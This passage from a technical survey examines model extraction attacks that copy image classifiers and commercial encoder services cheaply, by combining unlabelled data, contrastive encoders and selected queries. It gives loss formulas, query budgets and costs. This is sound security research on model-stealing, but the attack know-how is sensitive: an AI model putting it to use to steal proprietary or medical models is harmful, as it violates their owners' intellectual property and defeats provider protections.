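Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch to copy two victim classifiers, one with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other with 97.36% accuracy on SVHN. Both victims were WideResNet-28-2 models, which have 28 layers and about 1.5 million parameters. The table gives accuracy, then fidelity, for each query budget.

| Victim | Attack | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
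|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fully supervised | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |
| SVHN | Fully supervised | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |

On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MixMatch with 250 queries achieved higher accuracy and fidelity than fully supervised extraction with 4,000, so the unlabelled images reduced the number of queries needed by at least a factor of 16. With equal query budgets, MixMatch's accuracy advantage shrank as the budget grew, from 35 percentage points to 7 on CIFAR-10 and from 17 to 3 on SVHN.

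The pool in these experiments was the victim's own training set with the labels removed, which is the best possible case for the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues did not repeat the attack with new photographs, so their figures show how many queries MixMatch can save under ideal conditions.

Because a classifier rarely misclassifies its own training images, the attack was close to ordinary semi-supervised learning. Berthelot and colleagues trained MixMatch with true labels on CIFAR-10 and reached 88.9% accuracy with 250 labels and 93.8% with 4,000, within a point of the extraction results. On SVHN, the results differ by less than half a point at every budget. The reduction in queries thus comes from the learning method and the pool, and would be about the same with any other accurate source of labels.

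A weak baseline could also inflate the savings. Oliver and colleagues found that studies of semi-supervised learning often neglect to tune the model trained on labelled data alone. In one published comparison, that model had an error rate of 34.85% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Oliver and colleagues got 20.26% after careful tuning, using the same network design as Jagielski and colleagues' victim models. The fully supervised surrogate in the table got 13.49% with the same number of labels, so it doesn't look like a weak baseline.

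Another reason to doubt the count of 250 is that Berthelot and colleagues chose MixMatch's settings using 5,000 labelled examples. They kept most settings fixed but adjusted two for each dataset, including $\lambda_U$, which was 75 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for SVHN. An attacker who copies published settings benefits from those labels without querying for them. An attacker facing a new task would have to guess the settings or use many queries to test them. Oliver and colleagues calculated that it takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples to be 95% sure that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one.

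A larger pool of unlabelled data also helps. SVHN comes with an additional 531,131 digit images that most experiments leave out. With 250 true labels, MixMatch had an error rate of 3.78% using the standard pool and 2.22% when Berthelot and colleagues added the extra images. Training the same network on the standard training set with all 73,257 labels gave a higher error rate, 2.59%. An attacker with many more images than the victim's owner could therefore train a better classifier than the victim, at least on an easy task. Dziedzic and colleagues attribute MixMatch's low query count mainly to its plentiful task-specific data.

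### The rotation loss and a larger victim

In a harder test, Jagielski and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. It ranked the correct class first for 84.2% of ImageNet test images and in its top five for 97.2%. The attacker had the 1.3 million ImageNet training images without their labels and sent 10% of them, about 130,000, to the victim.

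MixMatch had been developed on small images, so this attack used the *rotation loss*, which was then part of the best semi-supervised method for ImageNet. The attacker turns every photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the surrogate to predict the rotation. This task needs no labels, because the attacker knows how far each photograph was turned. To recognise that a photograph of a dog is upside down, a network has to learn something about legs, heads and the ground, and the same features help it to classify dogs. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018), which proposed the task, found that as a network got better at predicting rotations, its features also became more useful for recognising objects.

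The surrogate has two final layers on top of the same features, one for the victim's classes and one for the four rotations. If $R_j$ turns an image by $90j$ degrees and $r_j$ is the probability that the second layer gives to that rotation, the rotation loss over $N$ images is

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=0}^{3}\log r_j\big(R_j(x_i)\big).$$

The attacker adds this to the usual loss on the answered photographs. Unlike MixMatch, the method uses unanswered photographs only to help shape the features and never assigns them a guessed class.

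Jagielski and colleagues trained two surrogates, a ResNet with 50 layers and one with 200. They also included a control trained on true labels, which many extraction studies lack. The table gives top-5 fidelity and top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most probable.

| Labels for 10% of ImageNet | Rotation loss | ResNet-50 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
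| True | No | 81.86% / 82.95% | 83.50% / 84.96% |
| True | Yes | 82.27% / 84.14% | 85.10% / 86.29% |
| Victim's | No | 82.71% / 84.18% | 84.81% / 86.36% |
| Victim's | Yes | 82.76% / 84.73% | 86.17% / 88.16% |

For the larger surrogate, replacing true labels with the victim's soft labels raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and adding the rotation loss raised it by another 1.4. For the smaller one, the victim's labels raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and the rotation loss then added almost nothing. The best surrogate had a top-1 accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for true labels with the rotation loss and 61.2% for true labels alone. The attack worked nearly as well when the victim returned only its five highest probabilities.

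These gains are much smaller than those on CIFAR-10. When the attacker queried the victim on all 1.3 million photographs, ResNet-200 reached 94.26%, 9.5 points more than with 10% of them. The rotation loss closed about a seventh of that gap. On CIFAR-10 with 250 queries, MixMatch closed about four fifths of the gap between the fully supervised surrogate and the victim.

The number of classes and the choice of method may both contribute to the contrast. Implementation also matters. Zhai and colleagues, who developed this use of the rotation loss, raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy from 80.43% to 83.82% with true labels for 10% of ImageNet. Jagielski and colleagues got a much smaller gain with a network of the same size.

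### FixMatch and stricter pseudo-labels

Jagielski and colleagues expected extraction to improve as semi-supervised learning on ImageNet matured. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) soon provided a better method in *FixMatch*, which is also simpler than MixMatch. The surrogate first predicts the class of a weakly altered copy $\alpha(u)$ of an unlabelled image, for example one shifted by a few pixels. If its highest probability is at least $\tau = 0.95$, the predicted class $\hat y$ becomes a *pseudo-label*, and the surrogate trains to predict it for a heavily distorted copy $\mathcal{A}(u)$. If not, the image adds nothing to the loss. Over $n_u$ unlabelled images, with $q_i = p_s(\alpha(u_i);\theta)$, the unlabelled loss is

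$$L_U = -\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_k q_{i,k}\ge\tau\big]\,\log p_s\big(\mathcal{A}(u_i);\theta\big)_{\hat y_i}.$$

The photograph in the MixMatch example has a highest average probability of 0.55, which is below the threshold, so FixMatch would not use it until the surrogate became more confident. Sohn and colleagues found that a much lower threshold reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 1.5 points, although it let more images contribute. The heavy distortion is just as important. When they replaced it with weak alterations, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

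With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for MixMatch. With 40 labels, FixMatch reached 88.6% and MixMatch 52.5%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with FixMatch and 10% of the labels reached 89.1% top-5 accuracy, compared with the 83.8% that Zhai and colleagues got from the rotation loss. MixMatch worked about as well with a victim's answers as with true labels, so FixMatch should too when the pool is the victim's own training set.

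The results with very few labels may be harder for an attacker to reproduce. Sohn and colleagues' 40 labelled images included exactly four from each class, which an attacker can't arrange without knowing the labels. Forty random queries to a classifier with ten equally common classes would miss at least one class about 14% of the time. Even with one labelled image from every class, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, depending on which images were labelled. Its median accuracy was 78% when the ten images were highly typical of their classes, and it failed completely when they were outliers.

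### FixMatch in extraction attacks

Extraction researchers have since used FixMatch under less favourable conditions. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal et al., 2023) attacked four ResNet-34 classifiers with 30,000 hard-label queries drawn from ImageNet. Its surrogate was an ensemble of five pretrained networks that vote on the answer. After using up its queries, the attack searched the remaining 1.2 million photographs for those that all five networks labelled the same way, each with at least 0.9 confidence, and trained the ensemble on them with the agreed labels as pseudo-labels.

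The table gives the group's accuracy before and after this step. Jindal and colleagues tried choosing the queries by the networks' average probabilities and by their votes.

| Victim's task | Queries chosen by average probabilities | Queries chosen by votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% → 82.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.6% → 50.1% | 47.9% → 49.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 62.8% → 60.8% | 64.8% → 62.6% |
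| Birds, 200 species | 38.8% → 39.3% | 33.3% → 30.8% |

The largest gain was two points, and three of the eight results got worse. Fidelity changed in the same directions.

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) used a more relevant pool to copy a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The victim was 90.16% accurate. The attacker had 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos of gallbladders and sent 5,000 of them to the victim, receiving hard labels. A pretrained ResNet-50 trained only on the answered frames was 66.39% accurate and agreed with the victim on 71.31% of test images. With FixMatch, accuracy fell to 65.57% and agreement to 66.39%.

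Raj and colleagues then designed a semi-supervised method, QueryWise. The attacker first trains an *anchor* model on the answered frames. A second model, the *student*, learns from the victim's answers and from soft pseudo-labels for the unanswered frames. The pseudo-labels come partly from the anchor and partly from a *teacher*, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. The fixed anchor keeps the student from drifting, while the teacher's pseudo-labels reflect what the student has learned from the unanswered frames. Like FixMatch, QueryWise uses only confident predictions. Raj and colleagues argue that soft pseudo-labels suit an imperfect pool because a hard label gives little information about an image that fits none of the classes well.

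QueryWise raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 71.31% and its fidelity to 74.59%. It also improved accuracy for the other three network designs tested, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. These differences are uncertain because the test set was small. The accuracy figures are all consistent with a test set of 122 images, which would make FixMatch's loss of accuracy equal to one image and QueryWise's gain equal to six.

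### When the pool doesn't match the victim

The poor results in these two studies are to be expected, given the assumptions behind semi-supervised learning. If the traffic-sign attacker's pool contains kitchens and shopfronts, the victim may label two similar kitchens as different signs, so nearby inputs no longer share a class. The pool's clusters are of kitchens and shops, so the gaps between them don't help locate the boundary between stop and yield signs. Pseudo-labelling then spreads the victim's arbitrary labels to more irrelevant pictures.

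In a related test on CIFAR-10, Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal from 2,400 labelled images, and varied how many of the four classes in the unlabelled data were among those six. When enough of the four classes were outside the six, adding the unlabelled images made some methods less accurate than training on the labelled images alone. The researchers did not adjust the methods' settings for this test, and doing so might have reduced the loss of accuracy. The survey *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022) also reports considerable losses when labelled and unlabelled data differ.

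If an extraction attacker draws queries at random from the pool, the answered and unanswered images have the same distribution, which is one of the conditions under which Oliver and colleagues recommend semi-supervised learning. The mismatch is instead between the whole pool and the images that the surrogate will later have to classify. Their experiment applies more closely to attackers who select unusual images to query, because the answered images then differ from the rest.

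Semi-supervised learning can tolerate some unlabelled data from outside the target distribution. STL-10, a dataset designed for semi-supervised learning, has 100,000 unlabelled images, including some of objects outside its ten classes. With 1,000 labels, FixMatch reached 94.8% accuracy on it and MixMatch 89.6%. *RealMix* (2019) presents a method for mismatched data and reports that it beat training on labelled data alone even when the labelled and unlabelled distributions had nothing in common. Attackers of commercial services can't match the provider's training data, but Liang and colleagues found that MixMatch generally raised fidelity in these attacks when the query budget was small.

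### When the answers are unbalanced

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but a real pool usually does not. For example, most road photographs might show speed limits and very few a level crossing. The surrogate is then trained on many answered examples of speed limits, becomes confident about them first, and gives confident pseudo-labels mostly to more speed limits. Training on these pseudo-labels strengthens the bias, and the surrogate may start to misclassify level crossings that it previously got right.

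Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses on Caltech-256 to this effect. Confident predictions were spread almost evenly over CIFAR-10's ten classes but concentrated in a few of Caltech-256's 256 classes. In the bird experiment, the most common species among the victim's answers were also the most common among the pseudo-labels. Limiting each class to 100 pseudo-labelled images did not solve the problem, presumably because rare classes had far fewer than 100 confident predictions.

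QueryWise tries to correct the imbalance with *logit adjustment*. While the student trains on the victim's answers, the method shifts each class's score according to how common the class is, so that rare classes have as much influence as common ones. Another remedy, *distribution alignment*, adjusts the guesses so that their mix of classes matches that of the labelled images. With 400 labels, it reduced FixMatch's error rate on CIFAR-100 from about 49% to 40%. But CIFAR-100 is balanced, and an attacker with a skewed pool would be matching the guesses to a skewed set of answers.

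### Unlabelled data or a pretrained model?

Neither Jindal and colleagues nor Raj and colleagues show that the unlabelled pool alone produced their small gains. Their surrogates were also pretrained, unlike the networks most semi-supervised methods were designed for, and a pretrained surrogate may already have the features it would otherwise learn from unlabelled images.

In 2018, Oliver and colleagues found early evidence that pretraining on another dataset could work better than semi-supervised learning. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the best semi-supervised method they tested had an error rate of 13.13%. The same network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on only the labelled images had an error rate of 12.09%, or 12.91% when they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. MixMatch and FixMatch later did much better than either approach. Pretraining on ImageNet gave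 no convincing results on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs.

In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with two much stronger pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2. Because DINOv2 with only a new final layer already reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from limited labels, they chose six harder tasks, including satellite images and diabetic eye disease. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched or beat FixMatch and three later methods, which also used thousands of unlabelled images.

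A large pool of unlabelled data may therefore save an attacker with a good public model fewer queries than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, but it may still help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several foundation models in different ways, combined their predictions into pseudo-labels and trained a single model on them. This beat the existing semi-supervised methods on most of their tasks.

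## What does self-supervised learning add?

Semi-supervised methods use the victim's answers and the unqueried photographs at the same time. With self-supervised learning, the attacker first uses the unlabelled pool to train an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a vector of features. The attacker then queries the victim to learn which features go with which class.

The rotation task could serve as this first stage, but extraction attacks mostly use *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to recognise whether two altered images come from the same original.

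### Matching two views of one photograph

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method from 2020, trains on batches of $N$ images. It alters each image twice at random, for example by cropping, mirroring and changing the colours, which gives $2N$ *views* $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_{2N}$. The encoder $\phi$ turns each view into features, and a small extra network $g$, the *projection head*, turns the features into a second vector $h_i = g(\phi(\tilde x_i))$. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, their loss is

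$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\text{sim}(h_i,h_k)/T\big)} .$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. The numerator grows as the two views of one photograph become more similar. The denominator also includes the similarity between view $i$ and the views of every other photograph in the batch, so the network can reduce the loss by lowering those similarities. The fraction is in effect the probability of picking the right partner for view $i$ from the other $2N-1$ views, and the loss is the cross-entropy for that choice. A lower temperature $T$ makes the loss depend more on the candidates that are hardest to tell from the true partner.

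Suppose a batch contains one stop sign and one yield sign, and $T = 0.5$. The two stop-sign views have a similarity of 0.8, and the first has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 with the yield-sign views. The fraction is about 0.62 and the loss 0.48. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0 and −0.2, the fraction rises to 0.78 and the loss falls to 0.24.

The choice of alterations determines what the encoder learns. If SimCLR only cropped the images, the network could match many views by their colours alone, so it also distorts the colours. This forces the network to rely on shapes and textures, but it could harm an attack on a traffic-sign classifier if some signs differ mainly in colour.

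SimCLR uses no labels, so it pushes two photographs of stop signs apart as if they were unrelated. In a pool with ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the images it pushes away from a photograph belong to the same class as that photograph. Images of the same class still tend to end up near each other because they share features that survive the alterations. After training, the attacker discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

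### Features first, answers afterwards

Unlike MixMatch, contrastive training doesn't use guessed labels, so wrong guesses can't degrade it. The attacker can also train the encoder before sending any queries, use its features to choose the queries, and reuse it against other victims that handle similar images. The disadvantage is that nothing in the encoder's training indicates which distinctions affect the victim's predictions.

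Self-supervised training on the pool gives the attacker features suited to images that ImageNet covers poorly, such as house numbers or ultrasound scans. A downloaded model also provides features before the first query, but it learned them from someone else's data. To train its own features, the attacker needs a large pool and enough compute.

### An attack built on SimCLR

Didem Genç combined a contrastive encoder with pseudo-labels in *Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from December 2024. The attack has six steps:

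1. **Learn features.** Train SimCLR on the unlabelled pool, with a ResNet-50 as the encoder.
2. **Query.** Use a selection algorithm to choose a small, informative subset of images, and record the victim's hard labels for them.
3. **Fine-tune.** Add a small classifier on top of the encoder and train the whole network on the answers.
4. **Pseudo-label by confidence.** Run this first surrogate on the unanswered images and accept its prediction wherever its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98.
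5. **Pseudo-label by similarity.** Give each remaining image the label of the labelled image whose features are most similar to its own.
6. **Retrain.** Train the final surrogate, again starting from the encoder, on all the answers and pseudo-labels.

FixMatch would ignore the images in step 5. Genç includes them because the confident predictions are mostly for images like those the surrogate already handles well, and training only on those images would leave out the more unusual ones.

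The victims were 94.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 94.9% on SVHN. The attacker queried them with images outside their training sets, but trained the encoder on a pool that included the victims' training images without labels. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

| Victim | Queries | Fully supervised | Encoder and answers (steps 1–3) | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 48.8% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
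| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 69.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 73.1% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 83.9% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 70.9% | 74.8% | 80.3% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 78.6% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 84.0% | 87.1% | 90.3% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the encoder. With 250 queries, the surrogate built on it was more accurate than the fully supervised one with 4,000, the same 16-fold reduction in queries that MixMatch achieved. Pseudo-labels then added between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points.

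The SVHN results are much weaker. With 2,000 queries, the surrogate built on the encoder did worse than the fully supervised one, and at every budget the pseudo-labels contributed more than the encoder. The complete attack also did worse than Jagielski and colleagues' fully supervised surrogate, by nine points with 1,000 queries and four points with 4,000. Their victim was 2.5 points more accurate and they queried it with its own training images, but these differences are unlikely to explain the nine-point gap. SimCLR's usual image alterations may partly explain the weak results, because cropping a house number can remove part of the digit or leave a neighbouring digit in view, and mirroring changes the shape of most digits.

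Genç measured only accuracy, so these experiments don't show how closely the surrogates reproduced their victims' mistakes.

### Does it beat MixMatch?

To compare the attack with MixMatch on CIFAR-10, Genç repeated it with queries from the victim model's training set, as Jagielski and colleagues had done. Genç's victim model was 1.35 percentage points less accurate than theirs.

| Queries | MixMatch: accuracy | MixMatch: gap to victim | SimCLR attack: accuracy | SimCLR attack: gap to victim |
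|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.98% | 7.77 | 87.68% | 6.72 |
| 1,000 | 90.63% | 5.12 | 90.36% | 4.04 |
| 4,000 | 93.29% | 2.46 | 92.50% | 1.90 |

The MixMatch surrogates were more accurate than the SimCLR surrogates at all three budgets. Genç nevertheless concludes that the SimCLR attack is better at every budget, because its surrogates come closer to their victim's accuracy. Those gaps are smaller only because the SimCLR attack's victim was less accurate. Both victims probably labelled their own training images almost perfectly, so the weaker victim's lower accuracy on new images would hardly have reduced its surrogates' accuracy.

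The SimCLR attack also used a network with about fifteen times as many parameters. Genç argues that this attack is simpler to carry out than MixMatch. That may be true, but there is no sign that it needs fewer queries. The comparison leaves out FixMatch, which needs fewer labels than MixMatch.

Genç's two sets of CIFAR-10 experiments also help show how much an attacker gains by querying the victim with images from the victim's own training set. Compared with queries from outside that set, these images raised accuracy by 1.7 points at 250 queries and by less than 0.6 points at the larger numbers of queries. However, the encoder had trained on the victim's images in both cases, so an attacker with none of those images might do worse.

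### Which steps matter

In Genç's CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-tuning the whole network worked better than keeping the encoder fixed, by 3.8 points with 4,000 queries and 2.8 points with 250. A fixed encoder with a single-layer classifier still reached 82.1% accuracy with 250 queries. With that many queries, a single-layer classifier did slightly better than a three-layer one, probably because the larger classifier overfitted the few answers.

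The confidence threshold made almost no difference to the surrogate's accuracy. With 4,000 queries and a threshold of 0.98, the labelled set grew to 44,328 images, 98.3% of them correctly labelled, and the surrogate trained on it was 91.5% accurate. With no threshold, the set grew to 54,000 images, 92.8% of them correctly labelled, and the surrogate was 91.2% accurate. The extra images seem to have roughly made up for the extra errors.

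When Genç used similarity to label all 50,000 unanswered images, 89.0% of the labels were correct, compared with 92.9% for the first surrogate's predictions. The complete attack uses similarity only for the images on which the surrogate is unsure, where labelling is harder. From Genç's figures, the surrogate's own predictions for those images were right about two thirds of the time. The thesis doesn't report how accurate similarity was on them.

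Adding the similarity step raised accuracy from 91.5% to 91.9%, which is about 27 more correct answers on the 6,000 test images. A difference that small could be due to chance. None of the variations chose queries at random, so some of the benefit credited to the encoder may come from the selection algorithm.

### The cost of training the encoder

With the encoder already trained, the rest of the attack took Genç between 8 and 11 minutes on a single RTX 4080 graphics card. Training the encoder with SimCLR takes far longer. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) needed 20 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train a smaller SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10, and put the cost at about $59.

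They also assumed a price of $1 per 1,000 queries, so reducing the budget from 4,000 queries to 250 saves $3.75, much less than the encoder costs to train. Training one for a single attack therefore makes sense mainly when queries are expensive, or when the provider limits them or watches for heavy use. An attacker can avoid the training cost by downloading a pretrained SimCLR model.

Genç did this with chest X-rays. The victim was a public DenseNet-121 network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and the attacker wanted to copy its pneumonia detection. The attacker had X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou and sent 600 of them to the victim. The first surrogate used a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and was 85.7% accurate. Pseudo-labels for another 4,616 X-rays raised accuracy to 88.8%.

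The test shows that the attack can work with data from another hospital, but it shows little about the value of training an encoder on the pool, because the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet. The 600 queries were also split evenly between pneumonia and normal cases, which an attacker without labels couldn't arrange. Genç doesn't report the victim's accuracy on these X-rays, so it is unclear how closely the surrogate matched the victim.

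### Other attacks that begin with an encoder

*Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also trains a contrastive encoder on unlabelled images, then keeps it fixed and trains only a linear layer on the victim's hard labels. The attack chooses queries that are far apart in the encoder's feature space, to cover the pool without querying near-duplicates.

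With 10,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim that was 87% accurate, the surrogate reached 85% accuracy, at least 15 points higher than three earlier extraction attacks. That lead reflects the combined effect of the encoder and the choice of queries. Genç's results suggest that fine-tuning the encoder might have improved accuracy further.

*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to commercial services. The researchers trained encoders either by contrastive learning or as autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. They expected features learned from the pool to reduce overfitting when there are few answers. After 1,800 queries costing $2.16, their surrogate agreed on 95.1% of inputs with a Clarifai service that detects sexually explicit images. Here too, the researchers chose their queries, sending the images the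 surrogate was least certain about.

### When the victim returns feature vectors

Some companies, including OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai, have sold access to an encoder, with or without a classifier. Customers send images or text, receive feature vectors and train a classifier on them. An attacker can train a second encoder to return the same vectors, then add a final layer for any task.

A vector gives the attacker much more information than a label. A hard label from a ten-class victim carries at most 3.3 bits, and two photographs of stop signs get the same label however much they differ. Vectors of 512 numbers also show how the two photographs differ and how close each is to every other image in the pool. The victim directly gives the attacker the kind of features that SimCLR would have to learn from the pool.

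Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, measured the difference using a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 as the victim. With a final layer trained on true labels added to each encoder, the victim classified CIFAR-10 with 79.0% accuracy and an encoder stolen with 9,000 queries reached 76.9%. The queries came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which could have raised the stolen encoder's score there, but the gap was even smaller on STL-10, where the stolen encoder reached 67.1% and the victim 67.9%. These figures aren't comparable with those for stolen classifiers, because the final layers were trained on the full set of true labels.

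In a direct comparison, a slightly different version of the attack reached 75.5% with vectors and 66.9% when the researchers added a classification layer to the victim and let it return only labels. The gap was wider when they reused the stolen networks for the digits in SVHN, where the network trained on vectors reached 69.6% and the one trained on labels reached 38.1%. Copying the vectors gave the attacker features that were useful beyond the one task the labels covered.

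In-distribution queries reduce the advantage of vectors over hard labels. When Sha and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-10 images, fidelity was 78.5% with vectors and 71.2% with hard labels. When they used pictures of house numbers instead, fidelity was 50.7% with vectors and 19.2% with hard labels.

### Two additions to the loss

The simplest attack on an encoder minimises the distance $d$ between the victim's vector $\phi_v(x)$ and the surrogate's vector $\phi_s(x)$ for each queried image. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, added a second term for a randomly altered copy $a(x)$ of the image:

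$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d\big(\phi_v(x_i),\phi_s(x_i)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(\phi_v(x_i),\phi_s(a(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

The second term needs no further queries. A contrastive encoder returns similar vectors for an image and its altered copies, so the attacker can reuse the victim's output for the original. If the attacker queried the copies too, training for 100 rounds with a new copy of each image each round would take 101 times as many queries.

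Liu and colleagues stole a CIFAR-10 encoder by querying it with 2,500 ImageNet photographs, then used the copy to classify traffic signs. The copy reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the victim encoder. Queries from the CIFAR-10 test set gave 78.8%, so in-distribution images gave no advantage. Unrelated photographs may have worked so well because an encoder does not have to assign them to a fixed set of classes.

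Cont-Steal, the attack by Sha and colleagues, instead compares each image with the others in its batch. If $s_i$ is the surrogate's vector for one view of image $i$ and $v_i$ is the victim's vector for another view, the loss for that image is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(s_i,v_i)/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\text{sim}(s_i,v_k)/T)+\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(s_i,s_k)/T)} .$$

This is SimCLR's loss with the victim supplying one of the two views. It moves the surrogate's vector for an image towards the victim's vector for the same image and away from both models' vectors for other images. When STL-10 images were used to query a CIFAR-10 encoder, this loss gave 71.4% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 45.7% for the simple attack.

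Sha and colleagues also compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 classification. The table gives fidelity.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 queries | STL-10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Simple distance | 78.5% | 49.9% |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The choice of loss mattered much less with in-distribution queries, where the best attack beat the simplest by six points, than with STL-10 queries, where the gap was 33 points. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *BESA* that when a provider deliberately distorts the vectors it returns, an attacker can often undo enough of the distortion to steal a better encoder.

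## How many queries can active learning save in theory?

Semi-supervised and self-supervised learning help a surrogate learn more from the answers it has, while active learning chooses which queries to make. For some simple classifiers, choosing them well greatly reduces the number needed.

### Finding a boundary on a line

Suppose a classifier labels road photographs "night" or "day" using only their average brightness, a number between 0 and 1. It labels photographs below a threshold "night" and the rest "day". The attacker doesn't know the threshold and wants to narrow it down to an interval no wider than 0.01.

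Suppose the attacker queries photographs at random. The threshold must lie between the brightest photograph labelled "night" and the darkest labelled "day". With $n$ answers and evenly spread brightness, that gap averages about $2/n$, so the attacker needs about 200 answers.

Bisection needs seven queries. If the threshold is 0.62, the attacker first queries a brightness of 0.5 and learns that it counts as night. The next query, at 0.75, counts as day, so the threshold is between the two. Each further query halves the remaining interval by testing its midpoint. After seven queries, the interval runs from 0.617 to 0.625. Narrowing the interval to a width of $\varepsilon$ takes about $2/\varepsilon$ random queries or about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bisection queries. For a width of 0.001, that is about 2,000 random queries or ten with bisection.

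The attacker can search the photographs they already have instead of inventing ones of the right brightness. They sort their pool of 50,000 by brightness and query the middle one, then the middle one of the remaining half, and so on. Sixteen answers are enough to label the whole pool. Querying 16 photographs at random would typically leave the labels of more than 5,000 undetermined.

### Extraction as active learning

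Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues generalised this idea in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. Their attacker knows which family of models $\mathcal{F}$ the victim $f^*$ belongs to, such as linear classifiers. The attacker sends at most $q$ queries, receives hard labels and produces a copy $\hat f$. The attack succeeds with error $\varepsilon$ and confidence $\gamma$ if, for every victim in the family,

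$$\Pr\big[\text{Err}(\hat f)\le\varepsilon\big]\ge\gamma .$$

An active learner has the same task as a model extraction attacker, but it queries a human annotator or an experiment instead of the victim model. Any active learning algorithm that works for a family of models is therefore also an extraction attack on that family, with the same number of queries.

An active learning algorithm can either choose its queries from natural examples the learner already has (*pool-based selection*) or construct any input (*query synthesis*). Constructed inputs can be meaningless, which makes them hard for human annotators to label, but a deployed model usually returns a label anyway. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose query synthesis because it assumes nothing about the attacker's data.

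Some of these results don't apply to an attacker limited to in-distribution queries, because the fastest attacks on linear classifiers construct their own inputs. The decision-tree algorithm can run on natural examples, but the researchers tested it on randomly generated inputs.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes computes $f_w(x)=\text{sign}(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights with length 1. Its boundary is a flat surface through the $d$-dimensional input space. Reducing the share of misclassified inputs to $\varepsilon$ requires about $d/\varepsilon$ labeled random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Active learning needs about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. Ignoring constants, for 64 features and an error of 1%, that is roughly 6,400 labels with random examples and 425 with active learning.

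Active learning achieves this saving with natural inputs if their distribution is log-concave, which is true of the bell curve but not of data with several separate clusters. Query synthesis does not require this condition. The algorithm Chandrasekaran and colleagues used keeps track of which weight vectors fit the answers so far, and constructs an input whose answer will rule out many of them.

They tested the attack on classifiers trained on several small datasets. The largest had 64 features, the pixels of tiny images of digits. The attack took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price, to bring the distance between the true and the copied weight vectors below 0.0001. That is about 14 queries per feature, the number bisection needs to reach the same precision on a line. The two classifiers would disagree on about 0.003% of inputs pointing in random directions, though the figure could differ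 for real images.

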